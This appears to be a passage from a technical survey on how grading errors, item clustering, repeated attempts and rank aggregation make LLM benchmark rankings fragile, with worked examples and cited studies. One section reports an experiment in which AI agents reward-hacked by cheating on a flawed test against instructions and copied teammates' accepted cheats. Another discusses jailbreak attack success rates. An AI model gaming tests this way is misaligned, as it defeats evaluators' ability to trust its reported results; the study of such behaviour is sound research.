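A consistent grading fault is worse, because it moves the score in one direction. Suppose B solves 416 of the 500 items, but the parser rejects 5% of its correct answers because of their format. B loses 21 passes and scores 395, behind A's 400. On a benchmark ten times as large, B would solve 4,160 items and lose 208, scoring 3,952 to A's 4,000. The gap is still about one percentage point, but the ordinary standard error of each score has fallen from 1.8 points to 0.6, so the wrong ranking looks more reliable.

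Clustered standard errors can't reveal this fault, because they measure how much clusters differ from one another and the fault affects every cluster equally. If an analyst put all the items into one cluster, the deviations from the mean would add up to zero and the formula would give a standard error of zero.

Wang found the same problem in a formula for estimating noise from a few answers per question. The formula had a small bias on every question, and its error was still about 70% with 2,000 questions. The error of a corrected version kept shrinking with more questions.

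### Breakdown points for dependent data

The classical breakdown point can also be misleading when data are dependent. Consider a series of measurements in which each value is the previous one multiplied by a number φ, plus some noise, with φ between −1 and 1. The usual estimate of φ multiplies each value by the next, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared values. If one value is enormous, the sum of products grows in proportion to it but the sum of squares grows with its square, which pushes the estimate towards zero whatever the other data are. Because zero is an ordinary value for φ, a definition of breakdown that requires the estimate to reach infinity or the edge of its range would miss the damage.

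*Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations* (Genton and Lucas, 2003) avoids this by not specifying in advance which values count as breakdown. Roughly, it defines an estimate as broken down when the bad data alone determine it.

This idea works well for bounded scores. A grader that fails every response gives every model 0%, so the score carries no information about the models. But the idea is too lenient for rankings. A fault would have to give B the win on more than half the benchmark, or 26 of the 50 repositories, to put B first regardless of the results on the unaffected items. Readers would want to know about much smaller faults.

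The dependence also differs. In the series of measurements, one bad value enters the calculation several times. Benchmark items each enter the mean only once, and they are linked because one fault can affect many of them. Genton and Lucas's work is useful here because it shows that the pattern of bad data matters as well as the amount. The cluster flip count applies that idea to rankings, but it is not their definition.

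### How much correlation real benchmarks have

Benchmarks that generate many questions from a few sources are obvious candidates for high correlation. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on choosing repairs for industrial equipment. It builds 5,180 questions of one type from 118 rules written by engineers, or about 44 per rule. The paper reports an average ρ of 0.90 across 30 models, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. On these figures, the questions provide little more information than one question per rule would.

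The reported ρ of 0.90 is probably too high. If it were correct, models would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for most rules, but only 7.3% of rule-model pairs had an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. De Silva and colleagues calculated confidence intervals that treated each rule as one observation, and these were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. This suggests a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The 0.90 may be the reliability of each rule's average score, which would be about 0.9 if single questions had a ρ of 0.2.

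An effective sample size of 500 is still less than a tenth of the number of questions. The disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between the top two models, because that test used the rules directly. Its p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.51, compared with 0.15 when every question counted as independent. Neither figure gives much reason to rank one model above the other.

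A tiny ρ can matter when clusters are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on one leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala called a gap unresolved if the benchmark was too small to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the 5% significance level. Of the nine gaps between neighbouring models, four were unresolved when items were treated as independent and six when they were clustered by subject.

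The median ρ for the difference between two models was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even this nearly doubled the variance. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, mainly because of large differences in particular subjects. Their ρ was 0.036, which gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621.

A ranking can be "unresolved" even when the gap between the two models is statistically significant. The published figures imply that the gap between the fourth and fifth models was still about 2.6 clustered standard errors, enough to pass an ordinary significance test. The gap between the fifth and sixth was only about 1.6, which is not enough. So of the two newly unresolved rankings, the fourth model's lead over the fifth remains fairly well supported, but clustering seriously weakens the evidence for the fifth's lead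 over the sixth.

The number of unresolved gaps also depends on how the analyst defines a cluster. In Kotawala's analysis, splitting each subject in half left five gaps unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. Random groups again left four, as expected. It isn't clear that subjects should count as clusters, because clustered standard errors treat the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set. The correction is too large for someone who only wants to know how the models perform on those 14.

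*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding model to look for clusters of prompts within subjects and other categories. The model converts each prompt to a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings are close together. All 15 sets of prompts showed some clustering, including three from HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, and four from Garak, a tool that scans models for security weaknesses. Some clustering is expected, because the test compares the prompts with randomly scattered points, and real text rarely looks like that. Prompts with similar wording also don't necessarily produce similar results.

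Their tests of actual results provide better evidence. They ran two small models 25 times on each of four Garak attack sets and found that grouping similar prompts improved predictions of held-out results. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Larger models might behave differently.

Clustering changed some of the scores as well as their error bars. One set of attacks tries to make a model produce control codes that can disrupt other software. On a plain average, these attacks succeeded 31% of the time against one model and 21% against the other. When Llewellyn and colleagues gave each cluster equal weight, the rates became 26% and 24%. With clusters labelled by people, they were 20% and 23%, which reversed the models' order. Equal weighting makes sense if the near-duplicates are an accident of how someone wrote the test,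 but the plain average may be better if their frequency reflects how often real attackers use each method.

### Failures that cause other failures

Items in these benchmarks fail together because they have something in common. When AI agents can see each other's work, one failure can also cause another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one incorrect test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited, and they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. If a grader counts only the tests passed, one agent's cheating could therefore inflate a whole team's scores.

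The effect depends on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and several other models also copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one in 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

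Clustered standard errors assume that the clusters are independent. In a connected network, a cheat can travel from any agent to any other, so the safest choice is to treat the whole network as one cluster. The experiment recorded 9,167 submissions but had only 12 networks, which probably helps explain why it had little power to tell whether cheating spread further in randomly connected networks (34% of agents) than in those where an agent's neighbours were also connected to each other (26%). Evaluators who want to test agents individually can prevent this dependence by giving each agent a separate environment. Those who want to study teams have to let the agents interact, and they will usually learn more from adding teams than from enlarging them.

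## Pass@k and pass^k: why repeated attempts magnify some errors

When a model tries each item several times, averaging over all the attempts dilutes a single grading error. But pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, and pass^k requires all k to succeed. Under either rule, one wrong grade can change the result for a whole item.

### Two scores from the same attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of passing an item on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k and passes all k with probability p^k. Averaging over the items gives

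pass@k = average of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

pass^k = average of p^k

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary pass rate, but they can diverge quickly as k grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical models with a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a 50% chance of passing each item on any attempt, while the second always passes half of the items and never passes the rest. The first model has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%, while the second scores 50% on both.

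Evaluators don't know p, so they make n attempts at each item and count the successes, c. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoided this bias by considering every possible choice of k attempts from the n and calculating the share that contain at least one success:

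estimated pass@k for one item = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems and reported pass@k for k up to 100. Their model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt succeeds. It comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o's pass^k fell from about 61% at k = 1 to about 25% at k = 8.

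Both estimates require n complete attempts at the item. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a mistake in which evaluators make one attempt and set n to the number of unit tests (small checks on the code) and c to the number that pass. A program that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1.000, although neither program works. In simulated data, this mistake raised scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the agents' ranking. The simulation doesn't show how common the mistake is. In a small trial on five real coding tasks, the agent's code passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

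### What one wrong pass is worth

If a model never solves an item, c is 0 and so is the item's pass@k. If the grader then wrongly passes one of the n attempts, the estimate becomes

1 − C(n − 1, k) / C(n, k) = 1 − (n − k)/n = k/n

If every attempt at an item fails but one of the n attempts is wrongly marked as a pass, the item's pass@k score rises from 0 to k/n, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include that one. With 200 attempts and k at 100, the error raises the item's score by 0.5. When k equals n, the score goes from 0 to 1. The same error would add only 1/n to the item's average pass rate, so its effect on pass@k is k times as large.

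This happens only on items with no other passes. If an item already has ten genuine passes among 200 attempts, an eleventh raises its pass@100 by 0.0004.

Suppose models A and B from the worked example each make 100 attempts at all 500 items, for 50,000 attempts per model. If A leads by 80% to 79% on pass@1, it has 500 more passes than B, and regrading 501 attempts in B's favor would put B ahead. If A leads by the same margin on pass@100, which counts an item as solved if any attempt passes, it has solved five more items than B. B would then move ahead if six of its failed attempts, about 0.01% of its total, were wrongly graded as passes, each on a different item it never solved.

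Errors scattered across items can distort pass@100 more than errors concentrated on one item, but this isn't true of pass@1. If B gets 100 wrong passes on one item, its pass@100 rises by at most 0.2 points, whereas one wrong pass on each of 100 unsolved items raises it by 20 points. B's pass@1 rises by 0.2 points in both cases. The 100 scattered errors could still have a common cause, such as a judge that is occasionally too lenient.

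### Occasional errors and constant ones

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of attempts on a tenth of the items, and the model can't solve any of the items in that tenth. Pass@1 rises by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 percentage points. On each affected item, the chance of at least one wrong pass in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so pass@100 rises by about 6.3 points.

Randomly rejecting some correct answers hardly affects pass@100, because the model has many more chances to pass. But a fault that rejects every correct answer fixes the item's score at 0 however many attempts the model makes. The table shows how several faults would change the expected score on one item.

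| Item and grading fault | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model never solves it; grader passes 1% of wrong answers | 0% → 1% | 0% → 63% | 0% → 0% |
| Model solves it 5% of the time; grader fails 10% of correct answers | 5% → 4.5% | 99.4% → 99.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Model always solves it; grader fails 1% of correct answers | 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 37% |
| Model always solves it; grader fails every correct answer | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

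The third row shows the reverse of the first. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a random failure, a model that would otherwise pass every time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing all 100 attempts. One wrong failure among n attempts lowers an otherwise perfect item's estimated pass^k by k/n. Published tests usually use a much smaller k, which reduces the effect. At pass^8, the same 1% failure rate lowers a perfect item's score to 92%.

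Wrong passes are especially common among items that a model rarely solves. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the expected share of passes that are wrong when a model appears to pass an item once in N attempts. If the grader accepts 0.5% of wrong answers, this share is about 5% when N is 10 and about half when N is 100. Human experts rechecked a sample of accepted answers and found the same trend, while language-model judges underestimated the errors. Adding judges may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that judges with shared blind spots can make wrong answers more likely to be accepted.

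These errors can also favour one model over another. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that on two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests, the accepted answers of weaker models were more often wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. The two findings are compatible, because a stronger model may produce fewer wrong answers but more convincing ones. The effect on pass@k depends on how often each model gets a wrong pass on items it can't solve, and neither finding establishes that.

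### Different leaders on the same tasks

*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one of its settings, the results were:

| Model | Solved at least once (pass@8) | Solved all eight times (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Sol | 80% | 32% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 68% | 24% |

Opus ranks last on pass@8 but second on pass^8, while Grok falls from a tie for first to third. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a wide gap between the two scores as a sign that success depends heavily on what the agent happens to try. A bank would have good reason to prefer Sol or Opus to Grok for work it can't check.

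The order on either measure could depend on very few attempts. Sol leads Opus on pass^8 by eight tasks to six. Regrading three of Sol's 200 attempts as failures, each on a different task that Sol passed all eight times, would put Opus ahead. Wrongly grading three of Opus's failed attempts as passes, each on a different task that Opus never solved, would lift it from last place on pass@8 into a tie for first.

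### What a large k measures

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of items that a model passes on at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Cover@0.8, for example, counts the items that the model passes at least 80% of the time. Plotting Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1 gives a curve, and Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

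To see why, take one item with success probability p. Its Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = p and 0 after that, and the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from 0 to p is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the items gives the result. The weights follow a Beta(1, k) distribution.

When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight. When k is 100, 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 4.5%, so pass@100 is almost the same for an item that the model solves one time in ten as for one that it solves every time. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of items that the model has any chance of solving. For pass^k, the same argument gives weights of kτ^(k−1), which concentrate near τ = 1 as k grows.

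On some tests, a model can reach a high pass@k through lucky guesses. Dragoi and colleagues tested a small language model on probability problems from OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark. The test set had only 30 distinct correct answers, and the model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem. A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random on each attempt would have a pass@1 of about 3% and a pass@100 of about 97%.

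Dragoi and colleagues also compared this model with five versions trained by different reinforcement-learning methods. On a set of integration problems, the version trained with GRPO ranked first on pass@1 (59.7%) and Cover@0.2, but third on Cover@0.8 (48.7%), behind the KL-Cov (56.3%) and PPO (55.7%) versions. On the average of five OMEGA tasks, KL-Cov ranked first on all three measures, while GRPO ranked fourth on pass@1, tied for second on Cover@0.2 and ranked fourth on Cover@0.8. So the choice of threshold can change a ranking, but a model with a large enough advantage may lead at every threshold.

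A lone wrong pass doesn't affect Cover@τ unless τ is very low, but regrading one attempt can still change the result for an item near the threshold. If a model passes an item on seven of ten attempts, regrading one failure as a pass changes its Cover@0.8 on that item from 0 to 1.

### When attempts depend on each other

Attempts at the same item tend to have the same result, mostly because some items are easier than others. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 10,000 attempts per problem by two models on two mathematics benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same problem. By the design effect formula, even unlimited attempts at one problem would then give only about as much information about the model's average accuracy as two independent observations.

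Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M independently chosen items and N attempts at each,

variance of the average pass rate = [variance of p across items + average of p(1 − p)/N] / M

More attempts per item shrink only the term that contains N. For a model with an 80% pass rate on 500 independent items and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same item, the standard error is 1.8 points with one attempt per item and still about 1.3 with thousands. The remaining error applies to claims about similar items outside the benchmark. For claims about the 500 items themselves, enough attempts can bring the uncertainty close to zero.

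Pass@1 also isn't enough to calculate pass@k when items differ in difficulty. For the model that always passes the same half of the items, the formula 1 − (1 − 0.5)^10 gives a pass@10 of 99.9%, but the actual figure is 50%. Bay and Yearick prove that applying the formula to the average pass rate overstates pass@k unless every item has the same success probability.

The effects above can occur even when attempts at a given item are independent, but shared conditions break that independence. Suppose an agent can always solve a task, but one session in ten starts with a broken environment in which every attempt fails. The agent's overall pass rate is 90%, and the independence formulas give a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. If all eight attempts take place in one session, both are actually 90%. An evaluator who ran only one session would see all passes or all failures, and more attempts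 in that session would not reveal the problem.

This kind of dependence may often be small. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 math problems and estimated a correlation of only about 0.0007 after accounting for difficulty. But they tested only one small model on text questions. Agents that reuse a machine, files or accounts have more ways to affect later attempts. Evaluators who can't give each attempt a clean environment, as Anthropic recommends, can at least spread the attempts over several sessions.

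### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) recommends replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success probability. The basic version starts by treating every success probability as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, an item's estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so one attempt wrongly graded as a pass raises it by only 1/(n + 2). Averaging these estimates over the items ranks models in the same order as the ordinary average pass rate. Each score also comes with a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value, and the paper advises against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap.

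They tested the method with 11 models and up to 80 attempts per problem on four mathematics competitions. On one competition, its ranking settled after an average of 27 attempts, compared with about 49 for pass@k. On another, it took 44 attempts, compared with about 70. On the other two, pass@k often failed to settle on the reference ranking.

The comparison favours the Bayesian method because its own ranking after 80 attempts is the reference. A model can be better at solving problems occasionally but worse on average, so a different order under pass@k isn't necessarily an error. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its uncertainty, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one, along with one for pass^k. The Bayesian estimate is a better choice for measuring average performance, but it doesn't measure the chance of at least one success in k attempts, as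 pass@k does.

### Harmful once, or safe every time

Safety tests often count a model as failing a request if it gives a harmful response at least once in k attempts. The share of requests failed this way has the form of pass@k, with harm as the "success". The share of requests on which the model is safe every time has the form of pass^k. The two shares add up to 100%, so wrongly marking one response as harmful can move a whole request from the safe share to the failed share.

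*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the higher rate had 392 chances to produce a harmful response to each request, while the other had one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful is 98%. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is more effective per attempt.

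Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 requests 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model, using highly random sampling and no attack. The judge found at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 31% for single responses and 88% for the best of its specialised attacks, which had about 50 tries. The studies used different judges, so these figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

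Repeated attempts can both expose real weaknesses and magnify judging errors. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 tries each, even if the model never did anything harmful. They also sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. With one response per request, all three grading methods gave an attack success rate of 0%. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100% for a rule that looked for refusal phrases, 80% for a trained classifier and 50% for a language-model judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. If that check is roughly right, the model was much less safe than the single responses suggested, but more than half of the successes counted by the phrase rule were errors.

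### When a large k is worth the risk

A large k is useful when one success is enough and a person or program can recognise it. For example, a proof checker can examine thousands of attempted proofs, and the failures use only computing time. Researchers also use pass@k to study the limit of what a model can do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to agents by varying the number of attempts and the number of times an agent may interact with its environment.

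For safety, a large k can represent an attacker who keeps trying or a product with many users. A harmful behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would probably not appear in a single run of a 500-item test, but it would almost certainly appear in a million responses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small evaluations to forecast how such risks grow with deployment scale. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution to model how success rates vary across requests, in order to estimate the risk from many attempts. A judge's occasional false alarms look like a small but real rate of harm, so they could distort such forecasts.

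Evaluators should choose k based on how people will use the model, and do so before they see the results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing a series of attempt budgets in advance and reporting the success rate at each, which prevents an evaluator from choosing the most flattering k.

A high pass@k is much less useful when nobody can tell which attempt is right. In the 500 mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, at least one of 256 attempts was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. Even with an automatic check, wrong answers that pass it may do harm. Stroebl and colleagues found that when they counted this harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

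The grader also has to be more accurate as k increases. To give wrong credit on no more than 1% of unsolvable items at k = 100, the grader must accept no more than about one wrong answer in 10,000. Few evaluators can show that a language-model judge is that accurate, but they can read the accepted answers on items with only one or two passes, where a wrong grade changes pass@k most.

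## Win rates, average ranks and Bradley–Terry scores

Most of the aggregates so far add up scores. A rank-based aggregate keeps only the order of the models on each task or in each head-to-head comparison. This limits the effect of one wildly wrong score, but a small error that reverses the order of two close models can matter as much as a large one.

### Average rank and mean win rate

To calculate an average rank, an evaluator ranks the models on each task, with 1 as the best, and averages each model's ranks over the tasks. This orders the models in the same way as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Here the tasks are the voters. A model's mean win rate is the share of its rivals that it beats, averaged over the tasks. With M models and no ties,

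mean win rate = (M − average rank) / (M − 1)

so the two measures always agree on the order.

Suppose models X and Y take five tasks of 100 items each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 64 | 70 | 58 | 66 | 69.6 | 1.6 |
| Model Y | 60 | 61 | 72 | 61 | 67 | 64.2 | 1.4 |

X has the better mean because it won task 1 by 30 points, but Y has the better average rank because it won three tasks, each by only one to three points.

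A fault in a single task can reverse either result. If a parser wrongly rejected 28 of Y's answers on task 1, correcting the error raises Y's score there to 88 and its mean to 69.8, which puts Y ahead of X. The average ranks stay the same because X still wins the task. If the parser instead wrongly rejected two of X's answers on task 5, correcting the error raises X's score there to 68. X's mean rises only to 70.0, but X now wins three of the five tasks and leads on average rank. The flip count is therefore 28 for the mean and 2 for the average rank when regrading affects one model's results.

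Ranks are most useful when scores have no upper limit, like the squared errors in Oh's forecasting results, because an extreme score on one dataset can only put a model last on that dataset. With M models and T tasks, one task can change a model's average rank by at most (M − 1)/T. Ranks therefore offer less protection when there are many models. Among 20 models on five tasks, a fault that moves the leader from first to last on one task adds 3.8 to its average rank.

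An average rank also depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose model Z scores 75, 62, 50, 40 and 45 on the same tasks. Z comes between X and Y on both of the tasks that X won, so Y drops to third on those, and Z comes last on the other three. X's average rank is still 1.6, but Y's goes from 1.4 to 1.8. Adding Z therefore puts X ahead of Y, although neither model's results changed. Their mean scores don't depend on Z.

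A developer could inflate a model's mean-win-rate ranking by adding many models to the comparison that are only slightly weaker. The favoured model can beat them consistently, while its rivals lose to them on some tasks. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on this tactic.

### Breakdown results for combined rankings

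*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) adapts the breakdown point to this problem. It starts from a collection of complete rankings, which on a benchmark could be one ranking of the models per task. The consensus is the ranking with the smallest average distance from the rankings in the collection. It is called the Kemeny consensus if the distance between two rankings is the share of pairs they put in opposite orders, and the Borda count if the distance is based on squared differences in rank.

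Two rankings are furthest apart when one is the exact reverse of the other, so a ranking, like a percentage, cannot change by the infinite amount that the classical definition of breakdown requires. Goibert and colleagues instead use a breakdown function. For each distance δ between 0 (no change) and 1 (complete reversal), it gives the smallest share of the data that an adversary must change to move the consensus ranking by at least δ.

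They prove two bounds on this function. The lower bound applies to any consensus of this kind, and gives a share of the data below which no attack can move the consensus by δ. The upper bound applies to the Kemeny consensus and comes from an attack that replaces some of the rankings that match the consensus with its reverse. The upper bound holds only if the data contain enough matching rankings to replace.

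Both bounds depend on the data, unlike the mean's fixed 1/n. With two models, the Kemeny consensus ranks the model that wins more tasks first. If that model wins 60% of the tasks, an adversary has to change the winner on just over 10% of them to reverse the ranking. Larger rankings can be more fragile. In one example with four alternatives, changing less than 5% of the data reversed more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny consensus. No distance was the most robust at every δ.

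The consensus is hard to move when nearly all the rankings agree, and easy to reverse completely when every possible ranking is about equally common. Goibert and colleagues also consider data split between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbours. A small change to the data can swap those two, but changing the rest of the order takes a large one. Closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard are in a similar position. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) derives breakdown thresholds for the Borda count and for the Copeland method, which ranks alternatives by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Both fall to zero as preferences become random.

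### The Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023 and is now called Arena, has no fixed set of tasks. A visitor submits a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie, so each vote is one item. A plain win rate would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each model i a score θᵢ and assuming that

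probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The likelihood of a set of votes is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to their outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_winner − θ_loser)) ]

The leaderboard uses the scores that maximize this sum. Only differences between scores matter, so the operators fix one model's score as a reference point. In the version Huang and colleagues studied, a tie counts as one win and one loss for each model, and a decisive vote counts as two wins for the winner and two losses for the loser. Chatbot Arena then rescales the scores to look like chess ratings, which doesn't change the models' order.

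At the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, each model's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number. Suppose a model had a 95% chance of winning a match but lost. Deleting that vote removes 0.95 expected wins and no actual ones, so the model's score has to rise to make the two numbers equal again. Deleting a loss to an equally strong opponent removes only 0.5 expected wins, so the score rises by about half as much. Deleting a strong model's surprising losses therefore raises its score the most.

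### Finding the votes that decide a ranking

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top of such a leaderboard. They call a leaderboard "top-k robust" at level α if removing a share α of the votes or less never changes which models are in the top k, regardless of their order. With 57,477 votes and α at 1%, this must hold for every possible removal of up to 574 votes.

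No computer could try every set of votes to remove. There are more than 10^194 ways to choose even 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study*. Huang and colleagues simplify the problem by comparing pairs of models. The top k changes only if a model outside it overtakes one inside, so they check these pairs, starting with the closest scores. The votes they remove can involve any models on the leaderboard, not just the pair being compared.

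For each pair, they use a method called Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. It gives every vote a weight, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if it has been removed. Calculus shows how quickly the gap between the two models would change if a vote's weight fell slightly below 1. The method assumes that the gap keeps changing at that rate until the weight reaches 0, and that the effects of several removals add up:

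predicted change in the gap = −Σ ∂(θᵢ − θⱼ)/∂wₙ, summed over the removed votes

Here wₙ is the weight of vote n. The program can find the most damaging set of a given size just by sorting the votes by their individual effects and taking those that shrink the gap most.

The prediction is approximate, so Huang and colleagues delete the chosen votes and refit the Bradley–Terry model. They report a reversal only if it appears in the new scores, which rules out false positives. The check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

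The method can still miss a fragile ranking because it evaluates votes one at a time. Several votes may support a score together, so that deleting any one of them has little effect but deleting all of them has a large effect. This is known as masking. When the method does find a set of votes that reverses a ranking, a smaller set might also do so. The numbers below are therefore upper limits on the flip count, and a dataset may be less sturdy than they suggest.

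### Two votes out of 57,477

The table gives the number of removals that Huang and colleagues found sufficient to change first place. They included basketball and tennis results for comparison.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes or matches | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
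| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-1106-preview ranked first, just ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Deleting two of GPT-4-0125-preview's losses, one to Vicuna-13b and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, moved it into first place. Both opponents were much weaker models, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B ranked 45th. A shortage of data doesn't explain the change, since GPT-4-1106-preview had played more matches than any other model.

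Lower positions could be even more fragile. Removing a single vote changed which models were in the top 10, and removing a different vote changed the top 20. Changing the top five required removing three votes, while changing the top three required removing 29. In every case, the removed votes involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

The two votes that decided first place were unusual. One visitor asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off before the end. Another asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred StripedHyena's list of general AI projects, which had little to do with C++. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare both pairs of responses, it chose the GPT-4 model's response each time. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have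 clicked the wrong button or not paid attention, but that researchers can never know.

These votes may well be mistakes, but their strangeness is weak evidence of that, because the method selects for surprising results. A model with a 95% chance of winning each match should still lose about one in 20, even if every voter is careful. GPT-5.1 also comes from the same developer as the GPT-4 models and may favor the kind of answers they give.

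The sports results also show that a ranking can be fragile without any grading errors. The official result of a basketball game is rarely wrong, yet deleting 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team. Huang and colleagues suggest that the best teams, like the best language models, are closely matched. An experiment on Chatbot Arena supports this. After they removed every match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 more deletions. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, which was still only about 0.1% of the votes.

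MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the better questions and judges probably explain its stability, but they didn't test this separately. Another possible reason is that MT-bench compared only six models, so its leader may have had a larger advantage. Its votes are also heavily clustered, with about 42 human votes per question. Removing 92 votes changed the leader, which is only about as many as people cast on two questions. Removing two whole questions wouldn't necessarily change the leader, since some of those votes would have favoured the other model. But the cluster flip count could be much lower than 92, and the study didn't measure it.

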